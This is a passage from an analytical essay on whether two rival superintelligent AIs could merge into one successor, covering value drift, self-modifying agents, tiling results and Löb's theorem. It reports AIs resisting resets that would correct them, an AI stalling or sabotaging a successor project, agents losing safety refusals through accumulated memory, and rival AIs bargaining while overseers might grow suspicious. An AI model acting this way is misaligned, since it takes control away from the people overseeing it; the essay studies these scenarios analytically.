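The same habit can also keep a model's goal from changing. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote the original instructions to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A long record of past actions seems to make a model repeat them, whichever goal it was pursuing.

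In one respect, the drift that Arike and colleagues observed quite closely resembles an agent changing its goals on reflection. When they asked GPT-4o mini for its goal at the end of the hardest runs, it usually named one that did not match its instructions, so the drift had affected its stated goal as well as its actions. But the models' parameters did not change, and a fresh copy with an empty record would have started with the right goal again. There is also no sign that any of the models had weighed up the goal and found a better one. Arike and colleagues tested only goals that came from instructions, whereas the successor would acquire A and B's compromise in training.

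*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two kinds of drift within a task. In one, the goal is missing from what the model reads later. In the other, the goal is still there, but the model no longer connects it with the right object. A successor could lose track of thumbtacks altogether, or it could keep the weights 0.6 and 0.4 but mix up which parent has which. A reminder might fix either lapse, but it would not help if the successor had thought about what a thumbtack is and reached a new conclusion.

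### Agents that change as they learn

Experiments in which the agent itself changes are more relevant to value drift. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found risks when agents retrained their own models, built up a memory of past work, wrote their own tools, or reorganised how they carried out tasks.

In one test, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of ordinary software problems three times and wrote down the strategies that had helped. Nobody attacked the agent or changed its parameters, but with these notes in its context, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

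In another test, models read records of which actions had earned good feedback and then handled a new case. The records led a medical assistant to offer reassurance and breathing exercises to someone who had been shot. In more than 60% of 40 test cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had worked before but harmed the people they were meant to serve. Models that trained themselves on tasks they had created also became less safe. Shao and colleagues followed two of these models over 200 training steps and found that safety declined gradually.

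*SEABench* (2026) objects that these comparisons do not show that the agents' own changes caused the failures, rather than chance or some other factor. This is a fair criticism of a simple before-and-after test, though luck is unlikely to explain a fall of 45 points. A more serious limitation for A and B is that the tests mostly measured caution, which a model can lose without gaining a new aim. Still, the agents lost something that their later learning did not reward. If the successor keeps improving itself based on how many paperclips it produces, its concern for thumbtacks might fade in the same way.

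*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) came closer to reflection by letting models decide what they should be. Six models each started with a blank system prompt, which holds the instructions a model reads before every conversation. They could rewrite it, test the new version in conversations, adopt it, and stop when they saw nothing left to improve. Across 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity kept recurring in their prompts. GPT-4o typically replaced about 30% of the prompt's distinct words each round, and one of its runs lasted 101 rounds, but the core values stayed.

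This is encouraging, but it shows only the content of the prompts, not how the models behaved. The same network, with the same training, also wrote every version from round 1 to round 100, so it could easily restore values that an earlier version had dropped. A successor that rewrites its own parameters would have no fixed network to restore its values.

Stroganov also tested whether the changes were improvements. For a sample of rewrites, the model answered a question under the old prompt and under the new one. The same model, working under the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which was which. GPT-5.1's new version lost 8 of 18 comparisons and won 3, with no clear difference in the other 7. For GPT-4o, none of 20 comparisons showed a reliable difference, although it described one of these rewrites as a "remarkable evolution". So GPT-5.1 often adopted changes that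 made it worse by its own earlier standards, which Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would never do. Tětek and colleagues worried about this kind of imperfect choice, although nothing here suggests that the losses grew exponentially.

### A hundred rewrites

Suppose the successor has a 1% chance of permanently losing the agreed goals each time it rewrites itself. Its chance of still having them after 100 rewrites is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 1,000 rewrites, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. To have a 99% chance of keeping the goals through 100 rewrites, the successor would need to reduce the risk to about 0.01% per rewrite.

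The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured such a rate, and the result depends heavily on the rate staying the same. If each rewrite is half as risky as the one before, because the successor gets better at checking its work, the chance of keeping the goals forever is about 98%. The parents may also be unsure what they have built. If the design is equally likely to carry no risk of losing its goals or a 2% risk at each rewrite, the average risk for the first rewrite is still 1%, but the chance of keeping the goals through 100 rewrites is about 57%.

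Results from long tasks give some reason to doubt that goals are lost at a constant rate. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model broke down in some runs and rarely recovered. This fits the assumption that a loss is permanent, but not the assumption that the risk is small and steady. These were failures of competence within a single task, so they are only weak evidence of how often an agent that rewrites itself would lose its goals.

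The calculation also assumes that every version starts from the one before it. If the successor instead restored its original goals at each rewrite, any loss of those goals would last only until the next rewrite, and the chance of having the wrong goals at any given time would be 1% rather than 63%. Most of the case for very long-lasting goals depends on making this restoration possible.

### What it would take to preserve goals for a million years

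Forethought argues that once AIs can do everything people can, it will be feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions, though it does not forecast that this will happen. The first step is to store the goals. A digital record can include extra information that lets a computer detect and repair damage, and keeping copies in many places protects it from local accidents. As Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, copying a model's parameter file is exact, whereas very small models that had to train each new generation reproduced their own instructions exactly only about 70% of the time.

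A perfect record does not help if the systems in charge no longer have the goal of following it, and Forethought treats this as a separate problem. For an important or unfamiliar decision, the institution could start up a copy of an AI in its original state, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask it what to do. AIs doing routine work could frequently return to a well-tested state. AIs that have had less time to drift could supervise those that need long experience.

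The institution could also ask many copies with slightly different histories and follow the majority. If three copies each have an independent 1% chance of losing their goals at a rewrite, the chance that at least two fail together is about 0.03%. If the majority restores any copy that disagrees, the chance of keeping the goals through 100 rewrites rises from 37% to about 97%. But voting only removes random errors, so it would not help if all three copies read the same physics textbook and drew the same conclusion about thumbtacks.

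For A and B, all of this depends on giving the successor the right goals at the start. Error correction would preserve an unintended goal, such as making staples, as faithfully as the agreed compromise. Forethought expects that people could solve the alignment problem with enough time and effort, but rivals on the brink of war may not have enough time.

The resets must also work without the consent of the AI they are meant to correct. A successor that has already drifted will judge a reset by its new goals and try to prevent it, as Everitt and colleagues' argument implies. So someone else must keep the original copies safe and have the power to use them. An institution made up of many AIs can divide these jobs among its members, but a successor that is a single mind controlling everything cannot easily do so.

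Even a faithful original might find a question about simulated thumbtacks as puzzling as its parents would have. Forethought suggests that a cautious institution could keep its AIs away from such questions and settle for an answer that is good enough. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, or even technological progress. In a compromise, the default answer matters because a rule like "only count steel objects" might take nothing from A but deprive B of most of what it could have had. Stopping progress to protect the goals would leave both parents with fewer paperclips and thumbtacks.

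### One merged goal or two agents in one body

A successor with two sets of goals might be less stable than one with a single goal. For example, the part designed to make paperclips might try to remove the part designed to make thumbtacks.

If the successor has a utility function, its goal is the weighted sum, and it has no separate wish for more paperclips at the expense of the rest. In the earlier example, dropping thumbtacks reduced its score from 0.72 to 0.6. A human might decide that the weights no longer mean anything because they come from the odds of a war that never took place. The successor could agree about where its weights came from and still have no reason to change them, since it would judge any new weights by the old ones.

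The picture of two agents fits better if training never merged the goals. A network might have learned one set of habits for wire mills and another for stamping plants, with nothing that reliably compares the two. Whichever set was active when the successor redesigned itself could then shape the next version. The same might happen if the parents joined two separate value networks and let each influence later training directly, without first combining their scores. A and B could test for this before the hand-over by offering the successor changes to its goals while it works on paperclips, and again while it works on thumbtacks. If its answers differ between the two tasks, it does not yet have a single goal.

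Even a properly merged goal does not protect the parents equally against mistakes. Judged by the successor's present goals, dropping B's thumbtacks would lower its score by 0.12, while dropping A's paperclips would lower it by 0.32, to 0.4. If the successor could miss a loss as large as 0.2, it might delete B's goals by accident but would notice the loss of A's. B therefore carries more of the risk of drift because its goals have the smaller weight.

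## What tiling results prove about trusting a successor

A successor that overlooks small losses might delete B's goals by accident, so B would like every version to prove that the next one is safe before building it. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) modelled agents that work this way. They wanted a design that would approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which would approve agents like themselves, and so on. They called these tiling agents because the design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles across a floor.

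The most straightforward version failed because Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, prevented it from approving a successor that reasoned exactly as it did.

### Approving a successor you cannot predict

An agent in this model has a goal and a proof system, T, made up of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. An action counts as safe if it achieves the goal or changes nothing that matters. The agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule.

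A parent builds a successor to think of things the parent could not, so it can't expect to predict each of the successor's actions and prove them safe one at a time. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares) discusses how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to visiting a new city. You might plan your driving route beforehand, but you don't plan each step you'll take, because you trust your future self to work that out.

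The parent therefore has to reason about all of the successor's possible actions at once. By reading the successor's code, it can prove that the successor will take an action only if T contains a proof that the action is safe. To conclude that the successor will take only safe actions, the parent needs only one more premise, that whatever T proves to be safe really is safe. It seems odd that the parent cannot accept this, since it already relies on T for its own actions.

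### Löb's theorem

Let □P mean "T proves P". Löb's theorem states that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. It holds for any system T that includes ordinary arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the counting numbers. The proof starts by supposing that T proves □P → P.

1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P", or □L → P. Systems like T can express sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
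2. If T proves L, it also proves the equivalent □L → P. A computer can check any proof, so T also proves □L, and from these two it derives P. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside T, so T proves □L → □P.
3. By assumption, T proves □P → P. Together with step 2, this gives □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T therefore also proves □L.
6. Steps 3 and 5 together give P.

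Let P be "melting down every factory is safe". A parent that accepted T's proofs of safety in general would accept □P → P for this P too. The six steps would then let it prove that melting down every factory is safe, and it could prove the same of any other action. So a parent that reasons in T can vouch for T's proofs in advance only if T is already useless. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. The parent can't vouch for its own future proofs either, so the obstacle doesn't depend on any flaw in the successor.

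### Why weaker successors run out

Let T+1 be the formal system T with an extra axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T+2 add the same axiom about T+1, and so on. A parent that reasons in one of these systems can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker one, so a parent that uses T+1 can approve a successor that uses T.

This works for only a limited number of rewrites. If A and B give their successor T+100, its next version has to use T+99 or something weaker. After at most 100 rewrites, the current version uses T and cannot approve another. Starting at an infinite level doesn't remove the limit. Mathematicians number such levels with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity, and any descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. An agent at the first infinite level has to pick a finite level for its successor, perhaps a trillion, which again limits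 the number of rewrites.

Each generation would also be able to prove less mathematics than the one before. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a monster that grows new ones, and every strategy eventually kills every hydra. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height but not for all heights at once, while PA+1 can prove both. A successor that is supposed to improve itself would lose abilities of this kind at every step.

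### Chains that never end

An infinite chain of systems in which each trusts the next is inconsistent in its simple form. In such a chain, T₀ has an axiom that T₁'s proofs are correct, T₁ has one that T₂'s are, and so on forever. No system has an axiom that its own proofs are correct. But raising every index by one turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁, so T₀ ends up trusting its own proofs anyway, and Löb's theorem applies.

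Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the chain by having Tₙ accept the next system's proofs only if the number n does not encode a contradiction in standard set theory. T₀ can prove this for any particular n but not for every n at once, which blocks the trick of raising the indices. The repaired system is consistent, but it proves that some number does encode a contradiction, so an agent using it would believe that standard set theory is inconsistent.

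Other endless chains have similar defects. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that if every theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models. They may be free of contradictions, but each proves some claim that is false of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and true only in number systems that also contain infinitely large "numbers".

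An agent that reasons this way could put off an important task forever. Suppose the successor owes B one shipment of thumbtacks, with no deadline. Today's version can send the shipment, but it waits because it proves that tomorrow's version will make sure the shipment goes out eventually. Tomorrow's version does the same, and the shipment never leaves. The claim that it leaves on some day n might hold in a number system where n is infinitely large, but B would still never receive the thumbtacks.

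*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) showed that naive approaches in one logical model lead either to this procrastination or to the Löbian obstacle, which prevents the agent from justifying even obviously safe rewrites. One participant in an online discussion found the paradox hard to take seriously because it depends on a decision problem that never ends. A and B could set a deadline for a shipment, but that's harder for a task such as preparing for the death of the stars, where they would want the successor to choose the time.

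### A countdown with a hidden number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other solution, parametric polymorphism, keeps a countdown, but no axiom specifies which counting number it starts from. They add a symbol k to T to stand for that number. The new system, Tₖ, has an axiom that if k is greater than 0 and Tₖ proves a statement, then the statement is true with k − 1 in place of k.

Suppose the successor acts when Tₖ proves that an action is safe for the next k steps. If k is greater than 0, the parent can conclude that the action is safe for at least k − 1 steps, which is sufficient in this model. The successor uses Tₖ, just as the parent does, so it can approve its own successor by the same argument, and no agent has to use a weaker theory than its parent, as in the move from T+100 to T+99.

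Tₖ is consistent, by induction on k. When k is 0, the new axiom never applies, so Tₖ is as reliable as T. If Tₖ's proofs are correct when k is n, the axiom holds when k is n + 1, so the proofs are correct in that case too. k can therefore be as large as we like, and anyone reasoning from outside the system can conclude that its agents are safe for a trillion steps or more.

An AI parent that reasons in Tₖ cannot take this outside view, because as far as it can prove, k might be 0. It is also unclear what k would represent to such an agent, or what it would mean for the agent to believe Tₖ. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say that their methods only partly address the underlying puzzles of rational coherence. Demski and Garrabrant write that such results cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an acceptable outcome instead of the best one.

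### Trusting a successor without proof

Much of this trouble comes from requiring proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this. A parent that is 99.9% confident in its successor's reasoning hasn't claimed that every proof of safety is correct, so the six steps give it no reason to melt down the factories.

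Such a parent still needs sensible probabilities for things it could work out but hasn't yet, such as whether a certain program will ever neglect thumbtacks. Ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. A standard argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a bookmaker could otherwise offer you a set of bets guaranteed to lose you money. But you can also lose money to a bookmaker who has just done more arithmetic than you, and that does not make you irrational.

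Logical induction, a framework that Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, therefore requires only that such bets be hard to find. The difficulty depends on how complex the bookmaker's strategy is and how much computing it needs. According to Demski and colleagues, an agent that meets this standard has many desirable properties, including some that help it reason about its own reasoning. This is the kind of self-trust the proof-based agents lacked. But the agent's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not had time to make them coherent, and the framework does not yet support a good version of the decision theory that Demski and colleagues want to use.

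That theory is updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai introduced in 2009. An agent using UDT takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. In the standard example, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you see heads, paying just loses you $10. But before the flip, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so an agent using UDT pays.

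An updateless agent should have little need to bind itself in advance. In the example where two countries roll a ten-sided die instead of fighting a war, suppose each can predict whether the other would keep the peace after losing. An updateless country that lost would still keep the peace, because before the roll it would have wanted to promise to do so.

### What Demski and colleagues proved

Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the opportunity. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties trusts itself at later moments.

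Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory in which the agent chooses a complete plan for every possible observation at once. The theorem assumes a fair world, where results depend only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks. Any plan that involves self-modification then has the same value as a plan that does the same things without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They don't find this very satisfying, because the agent settles everything in one calculation at the start, which no powerful agent could realistically manage, and there is no later decision for it to trust.

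UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic, but it can miss the best outcome. Suppose an agent has to press a green or a red button twice, with its memory of the first press erased. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, the expected value of pressing red is 0.8 × $5 = $4, and that of pressing green is only 0.2 × $10 = $2. So it presses red both times and gets $5 instead of $10. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1. A successor that made separate decisions in thousands of star systems could easily face problems like this one.

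Demski and colleagues first proved that UDT 1.0 tiles if it never falls into such traps, but that condition assumes most of what they wanted to explain. Their main theorem makes a weaker assumption, that the agent knows its later actions will follow UDT 1.0 without knowing what those actions will be. The agent can still conclude that it has nothing to gain by changing itself, which is Vingean reflection without the Löbian obstacle.

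The theorem still depends on strong assumptions. It requires that each modification change the agent's response to only one observation and not force any further modifications. A successor that replaced its whole network would change its responses to almost everything, so the theorem does not cover the rewrites that worry A and B most. Demski and colleagues expect to relax this limit, but probably not to remove it for agents that learn, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change.

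The agent also has to estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They present their results as mathematical sketches and offer only conjectures about how to extend them to agents with limited time to think.

### A reliable reasoner with the wrong goal

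Demski and Garrabrant treat tiling as one part of a larger problem, robust delegation, in which an agent wants to build a more intelligent successor that will help it achieve its goals. The agent starts with all the power because it decides exactly what to build, but in another sense the successor has all the power because it is so much more intelligent. The agent may not fully understand its own goals, and the successor has to respect them even in situations the agent could not have understood.

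The tiling theorems address trust in a successor's reasoning. They don't address value loading, the problem of giving the successor the right goal in the first place. Value loading matters most when agents build a new system, as A and B do, instead of continuing as themselves. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, the goal is a formula that parent and successor share. In Demski and colleagues' model, the utility function stays fixed and self-modification changes only how the agent acts.

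A successor that training has left wanting staples could therefore meet every condition in these theorems, and each version would have good reason to trust the next to make staples. The proof-based approach might not establish even this trust in a trained network, because there is no readable code from which the parent could prove that the network acts only on proofs of safety.

A safeguard against a slightly wrong goal may not last either. Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilizers, agents that avoid pushing an imperfect score to its extreme. A quantilizer starts from a set of options that its makers trust on average and picks at random from the best few per cent. If the score is off by 0.001 on average across all the options, choosing from the top 1% limits the expected overestimate to 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. A and B might like a successor this cautious, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that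 a quantilizer has no special reason to keep this rule when it improves itself or builds new agents, so the caution might disappear the first time it does either.

### When two parents have to agree

None of these models has two parents with different goals, and Demski and colleagues' definition of trust needs some adjustment to fit a compromise. In the earlier example with square-root utilities, the successor gives A a utility of about 0.83, but A would get 1 if it could raise its own weight to 1. A would therefore modify even a perfectly faithful successor if it had the chance, and so would B.

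Demski and colleagues note that trust is always relative to a set of possible modifications. An adjusted definition could count only the changes that both parents would accept. A and B would then jointly trust a successor if no available change would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. Like the Pareto condition, this test would rule out a successor that pursues staples, but not one that gives thumbtacks a weight of 0.01, since A would refuse to correct the weight. B also needs evidence that the weights match the contract.

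The two parents may also reason differently. According to the reference page *Tiling Agents*, trust through formal proof assumes that all the agents share the same axioms. Two AIs with separate histories might not share them. If A reasons in T+5 and B in T+3, and each will approve only a successor whose system it can prove sound, the strongest system in this series that both will accept is T+2, which would make the successor weaker than either parent. If A relies on standard set theory and B uses the repaired chain, whose first system proves set theory inconsistent, B will reject any successor that assumes A's mathematics.

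Probabilistic parents face a similar difficulty with their priors, the beliefs they start from. Demski and colleagues' main theorem requires the agent to be certain that it follows its own decision procedure. Suppose A is certain that the successor will follow UDT 1.0, but B thinks there is a 5% chance that training left it with some other habit. Even if every condition holds for A's beliefs, the theorem gives B no assurance, so B would be taking a gamble if it accepted the merger.

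Löb's theorem can also let A and B cooperate without either having to commit first. Suppose each signs the merger contract if it can prove, from the other's code, that the other will sign. Let P be "both sign". If there is a proof of P, both will find it and sign, which makes P true. So they can prove □P → P, and Löb's theorem then gives them P. They don't need identical proof systems, as long as both systems include enough common arithmetic to carry out the argument. Critch (2016), working on a bounded version of the theorem, calls "Löbian" cooperation robust because it doesn't depend on how the other agent is implemented.

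Rivals might therefore find it easier to prove that they will both sign than to prove that the successor will be safe. The first proof concerns two decisions that the parents are about to make, and it helps bring those decisions about, whereas a proof of safety cannot make the successor safe.

### Decision procedures closed under merging

A set is closed under an operation if applying the operation to its members always gives another member. Whole numbers, for example, are closed under addition but not under division. Tiling theorems try to establish that a decision procedure is closed under self-modification, meaning that an agent that uses it, and could rewrite itself, would choose to keep using it.

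Dai suggested that AIs able to merge would use decision procedures that are also closed under merging, so that the successor would use the same procedure as its parents. He was replying to a commenter's concern that weights that shift with the evidence might force two ordinary agents to merge into something of a different kind. Dai suspected that UDT might already be closed under merging, at least ignoring uncertainty about logic and mathematics, but said he had not spent much time on the question.

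He didn't give an argument, but there is a natural one for UDT 1.1. Let π be a complete plan for the successor, and let w be A's starting weight. Suppose the successor chooses the plan that maximises

w × E_A(u_A | π) + (1 − w) × E_B(u_B | π),

where u_A and u_B are the parents' utilities, and E_A and E_B are expected values according to what each parent believed at the hand-over. This is an updateless agent, because it chooses its whole plan from beliefs it held at the start.

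An updateless successor also acts as if it had adjusted the weights after a discovery. In the earlier example of the moon that may contain iron, its plan for what to do if it finds iron counts A's utility at 0.4 and B's at 0.1. Its formula never changes, so Critch and Russell's result describes what such a successor would do and gives no reason to build another kind of agent.

This falls well short of a proof of closure. A proof would have to specify which successors the parents can build and what each parent can expect without a merger. It would have to show that the parents can always find a successor that uses UDT. They must both prefer this successor to not merging, and no other available design can be better for both. The proof would also have to show that the successor tiles and can still merge with a third AI. Adding a third weighted term to the formula is easy, but the proof would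 still have to show that all the parties would accept the result.

Ties are a difficulty because, with linear utilities and identical beliefs, a successor that weights both sides equally is indifferent between a 60–40 split and any other. The tiling theorems show that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, but they do not rule out changes to which it is indifferent. Such a successor could therefore rewrite itself to give A everything without any loss by its own utility function. A lottery over the weights would avoid this particular tie, but a general proof would still have to deal with ties.

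Dai set aside a harder problem. Real parents will not have worked out every mathematical consequence of their beliefs, and Demski and colleagues regard the early beliefs of such agents as basically arbitrary. Suppose A starts 90% confident that some enormous number is prime and B only 10% confident, neither for any good reason. If the successor computes that the number is prime, the formula weights A's utility nine times as heavily as B's from then on. After a second, independent result of the same kind, A has about 99% of the weight.

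B could ask to exclude bets on pure mathematics, but it may be hard to decide which bets count. For example, predicting whether a factory design will work requires both facts about steel and a long calculation. Demski and colleagues would like an updateless agent to act as if it had learned from its calculations unless it has a good reason not to, but they don't yet know how to build one that does.

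## Whether the risk should make rational agents refuse to merge

If A and B merge without a proof that the successor will pursue their compromise, it might use everything they own for a goal neither of them wants, such as making staples. In *AI-2027 Response*, a commentary on Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Gatlen Culp argues that the scenario's two AIs might prefer to fight rather than accept that kind of uncertainty.

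### Culp's objections

Culp agrees that the two AIs could gain from a deal, but he has doubts about whether they could carry it out. Even a much weaker AI could do serious harm, for instance by getting China to threaten American laboratories or bomb data centres. He puts the chance at 69.9% that DeepCent, his name for the Chinese AI, has enough influence to make Agent-5 prefer a deal, assuming negotiation itself had no drawbacks. Like all his figures, this one is an intuition.

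DeepCent would have difficulty checking the work of Agent-5, which is far more capable, and Culp compares this to the lemon problem in economics. Buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones offer less for all of them, so the owners of good cars stop selling. DeepCent would similarly ask for better terms to make up for what it couldn't check, and Agent-5 might not grant them.

The AIs would also have to solve the alignment problem and reconcile two sets of values, each entangled with an entire network. Culp thinks it 90.1% likely that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with over 99% accuracy. During that time, human overseers might become suspicious, or somebody else might build a better model. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a race in which two American companies are only a month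 behind the leader. A joint design that took a year would be far too slow for that race, although rivals that close in ability might understand each other's work.

Like Salib, Culp expects an AI that builds a successor alone to hesitate too. He gives Agent-4 a 7.4% chance of aligning Agent-5 well enough within the story's one-month timeframe. If Agent-4 didn't believe it had succeeded, he estimates a 58.2% chance that it would delay the project by at least three months through stalling or sabotage.

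A merger would probably be slow and risky, but fighting is risky too. In Culp's example, a war has a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent in control. Both would do better with a merger meant to give Agent-5 80% of the value and DeepCent 20%, as long as the successor was less than 50% likely to go wrong. Culp uses the example to argue instead for a lottery over which AI survives, which doesn't require building a successor.

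### A model of the choice

The model below is an original illustration and not a published result, and its numbers are only examples. Let s be a parent's share, meaning the part of the total value that the agreement promises it, whether through a division of the matter or a lottery over the weights. Let r be the joint risk, the chance that the successor ends up with a goal that is worthless to both parents. A parent should merge if

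s(1 − r) ≥ its outside option.

Suppose A has a 0.6 probability of winning a war that would destroy 20% of everything at stake. If it won, A would build its own successor, with a 10% risk that the successor ends up with the wrong goal. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432 to A. If a merger offers A a share of 0.6, and r is the risk that the joint successor ends up with the wrong goal, A should accept as long as 0.6(1 − r) is at least 0.432, which allows a risk of up to 28%. This limit would be lower if A had a better alternative to merging.

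| What A does if it doesn't merge | Value to A | Highest joint risk A should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Fights, then builds its own successor | 0.432 | 28% |
| Fights, then carries on without a successor | 0.48 | 20% |
| Divides everything peacefully, then builds its own successor | 0.54 | 10% |
| Divides everything peacefully and carries on without a successor | 0.60 | 0% |

B, with a 40% chance of winning and a share of 0.4, has the same limits.

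A joint risk of 10% wouldn't count against the merger for a parent that would face a 10% risk anyway, because only the extra risk matters. How much extra risk a parent should accept depends on how much it would lose from war. If peace is available without a merger, it should accept none unless the merger brings some other gain. For example, if a single successor could get 5% more value out of the same resources because it has no border to guard, the limit in the third row would rise from 10% to about 14%.

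Whether a parent should merge therefore depends largely on whether it can do without a successor. Suppose Culp's 7.4% were the chance of success for any new successor, joint or separate. Merging would be worth 0.6 × 0.074, or about 0.044, to A, and fighting to build its own successor would be worth about 0.036. Both values are very low, but merging is still better. If A could stay as it is after winning the war, fighting would be worth 0.48, and A should fight. Culp's objection is strongest for an AI that expects to run the galaxy for a very long time without replacing itself or changing as it learns, and it is hard to see how an AI could do that.

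Value drift mostly cancels in the same way. If the earlier example's 1% risk per rewrite applies to joint and separate successors alike, merging and fighting lose the same proportion of their value. But a slightly higher rate for the joint successor can make fighting the better choice, because the difference compounds. If the joint successor's risk per rewrite is 1.3% and the separate one's is 1%, then after 100 rewrites merging is worth about 0.162 to A and fighting about 0.176. Merging is better only if the joint successor's rate is below about 1.22% over 100 rewrites, or about 1.02% over 1,000. A parent that cares about the distant future therefore needs to know whether a compromise drifts even slightly faster than a single parent's goal, which nobody has measured.

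### Losing to the other parent and losing to staples

So far, every failure in the model has hurt both parents. Suppose instead that there is no danger of staples, but the successor has a 30% chance of adopting A's goals outright, as it might after training that rarely put A and B in conflict. B's share of 0.4 is now worth 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Fighting is worth 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288 to B, so B refuses to merge.

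A can get B to agree by raising B's share to about 0.412, which makes the merger worth slightly more than 0.288 to B. A would still expect 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.588, or about 0.71, compared with 0.432 from fighting. Merging remains better for A than fighting until B's share reaches about 0.81.

If the 30% risk is that the successor will make staples, which neither parent values, no change in the shares will make the merger acceptable to both. The merger then produces, on average, 0.7 of its potential value, but A needs at least 0.432 of that potential value and B at least 0.288, a total of 0.72. If the risk is instead a bias toward one parent, they can offset it when they set the shares, because a bias only moves value between them.

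Compensation for a bias works only if the parents roughly agree on how large it is. If B thinks the successor is 50% likely to side with A, B will ask for a share of 0.576. But if A sees no bias, it would expect only 0.424 from that deal and would rather fight. This is close to the lemon problem that Culp describes. A generous offer also does little to reassure a parent that suspects deliberate cheating, because an Agent-5 that had rigged the successor could promise DeepCent any share.

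### How much a near miss costs

The model treats any unintended goal as a total loss, which may be too harsh. If a successor makes paperclips slightly thinner than A would like, its goal isn't quite the one A intended, but A might be nearly as happy. If a near miss like this keeps half the value, in joint and separate successors alike, the 28% limit rises to 48%. If it keeps 79% of the value, A should merge even if the joint successor is certain to miss the intended goal.

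*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies when a small omission from an AI's objective causes great harm. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world but scores a robot on only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot can't keep raising some features without lowering others. If the world settles into a final state, every feature left out of the score ends up at its lowest possible level, because as long as one stood higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise its score.

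Whether this is a disaster depends on the person's preferences. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete score will eventually leave the person arbitrarily badly off, under two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one feature missing from the score must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns, with some technical assumptions, satisfy the first condition. In their example, the designer of a recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the score includes only two of these. Overall utility rises for a while and then falls below its starting level, whichever two are included.

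If A is a pure paperclip maximiser, it can lose no more than the paperclips it would otherwise have had, because it can't have fewer than zero. A parent that cares about something like human flourishing can lose more, because some outcomes are worse for it than an empty galaxy. If failure would leave it with nothing, a parent that could carry on without a successor after a war might accept a joint risk of up to 20%. If failure would instead be as bad for it as its share of 0.6 is good, that limit drops to 10%.

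A joint successor may also miss more of its intended goals than a successor built by either parent alone. Suppose A and B each care about six features of the world, with no overlap, and training can teach a successor at most eight. Either parent alone could build a successor that learned all six of that parent's features, but a joint successor would miss at least four of the twelve.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The person benefits if the robot leaves every unmentioned feature as it found it. The person can also benefit from rewriting the score at regular intervals, provided that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. Parents that have shut down can't rewrite anything, but a parent that won a war and built its own successor could stay on and correct that successor. This is a reason to expect a jointly built successor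 to be riskier than one built separately.

In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith examines a more sweeping claim, which he finds in Yudkowsky's work, that extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong goal tends to produce a worthless world. The closest thing to a formal argument he has seen is that two goals may agree well over a familiar range of outcomes but stop agreeing over the vastly larger range that a very powerful optimiser searches. On this argument, the outcome that is best by the wrong goal is no better by the right one than an outcome picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little.

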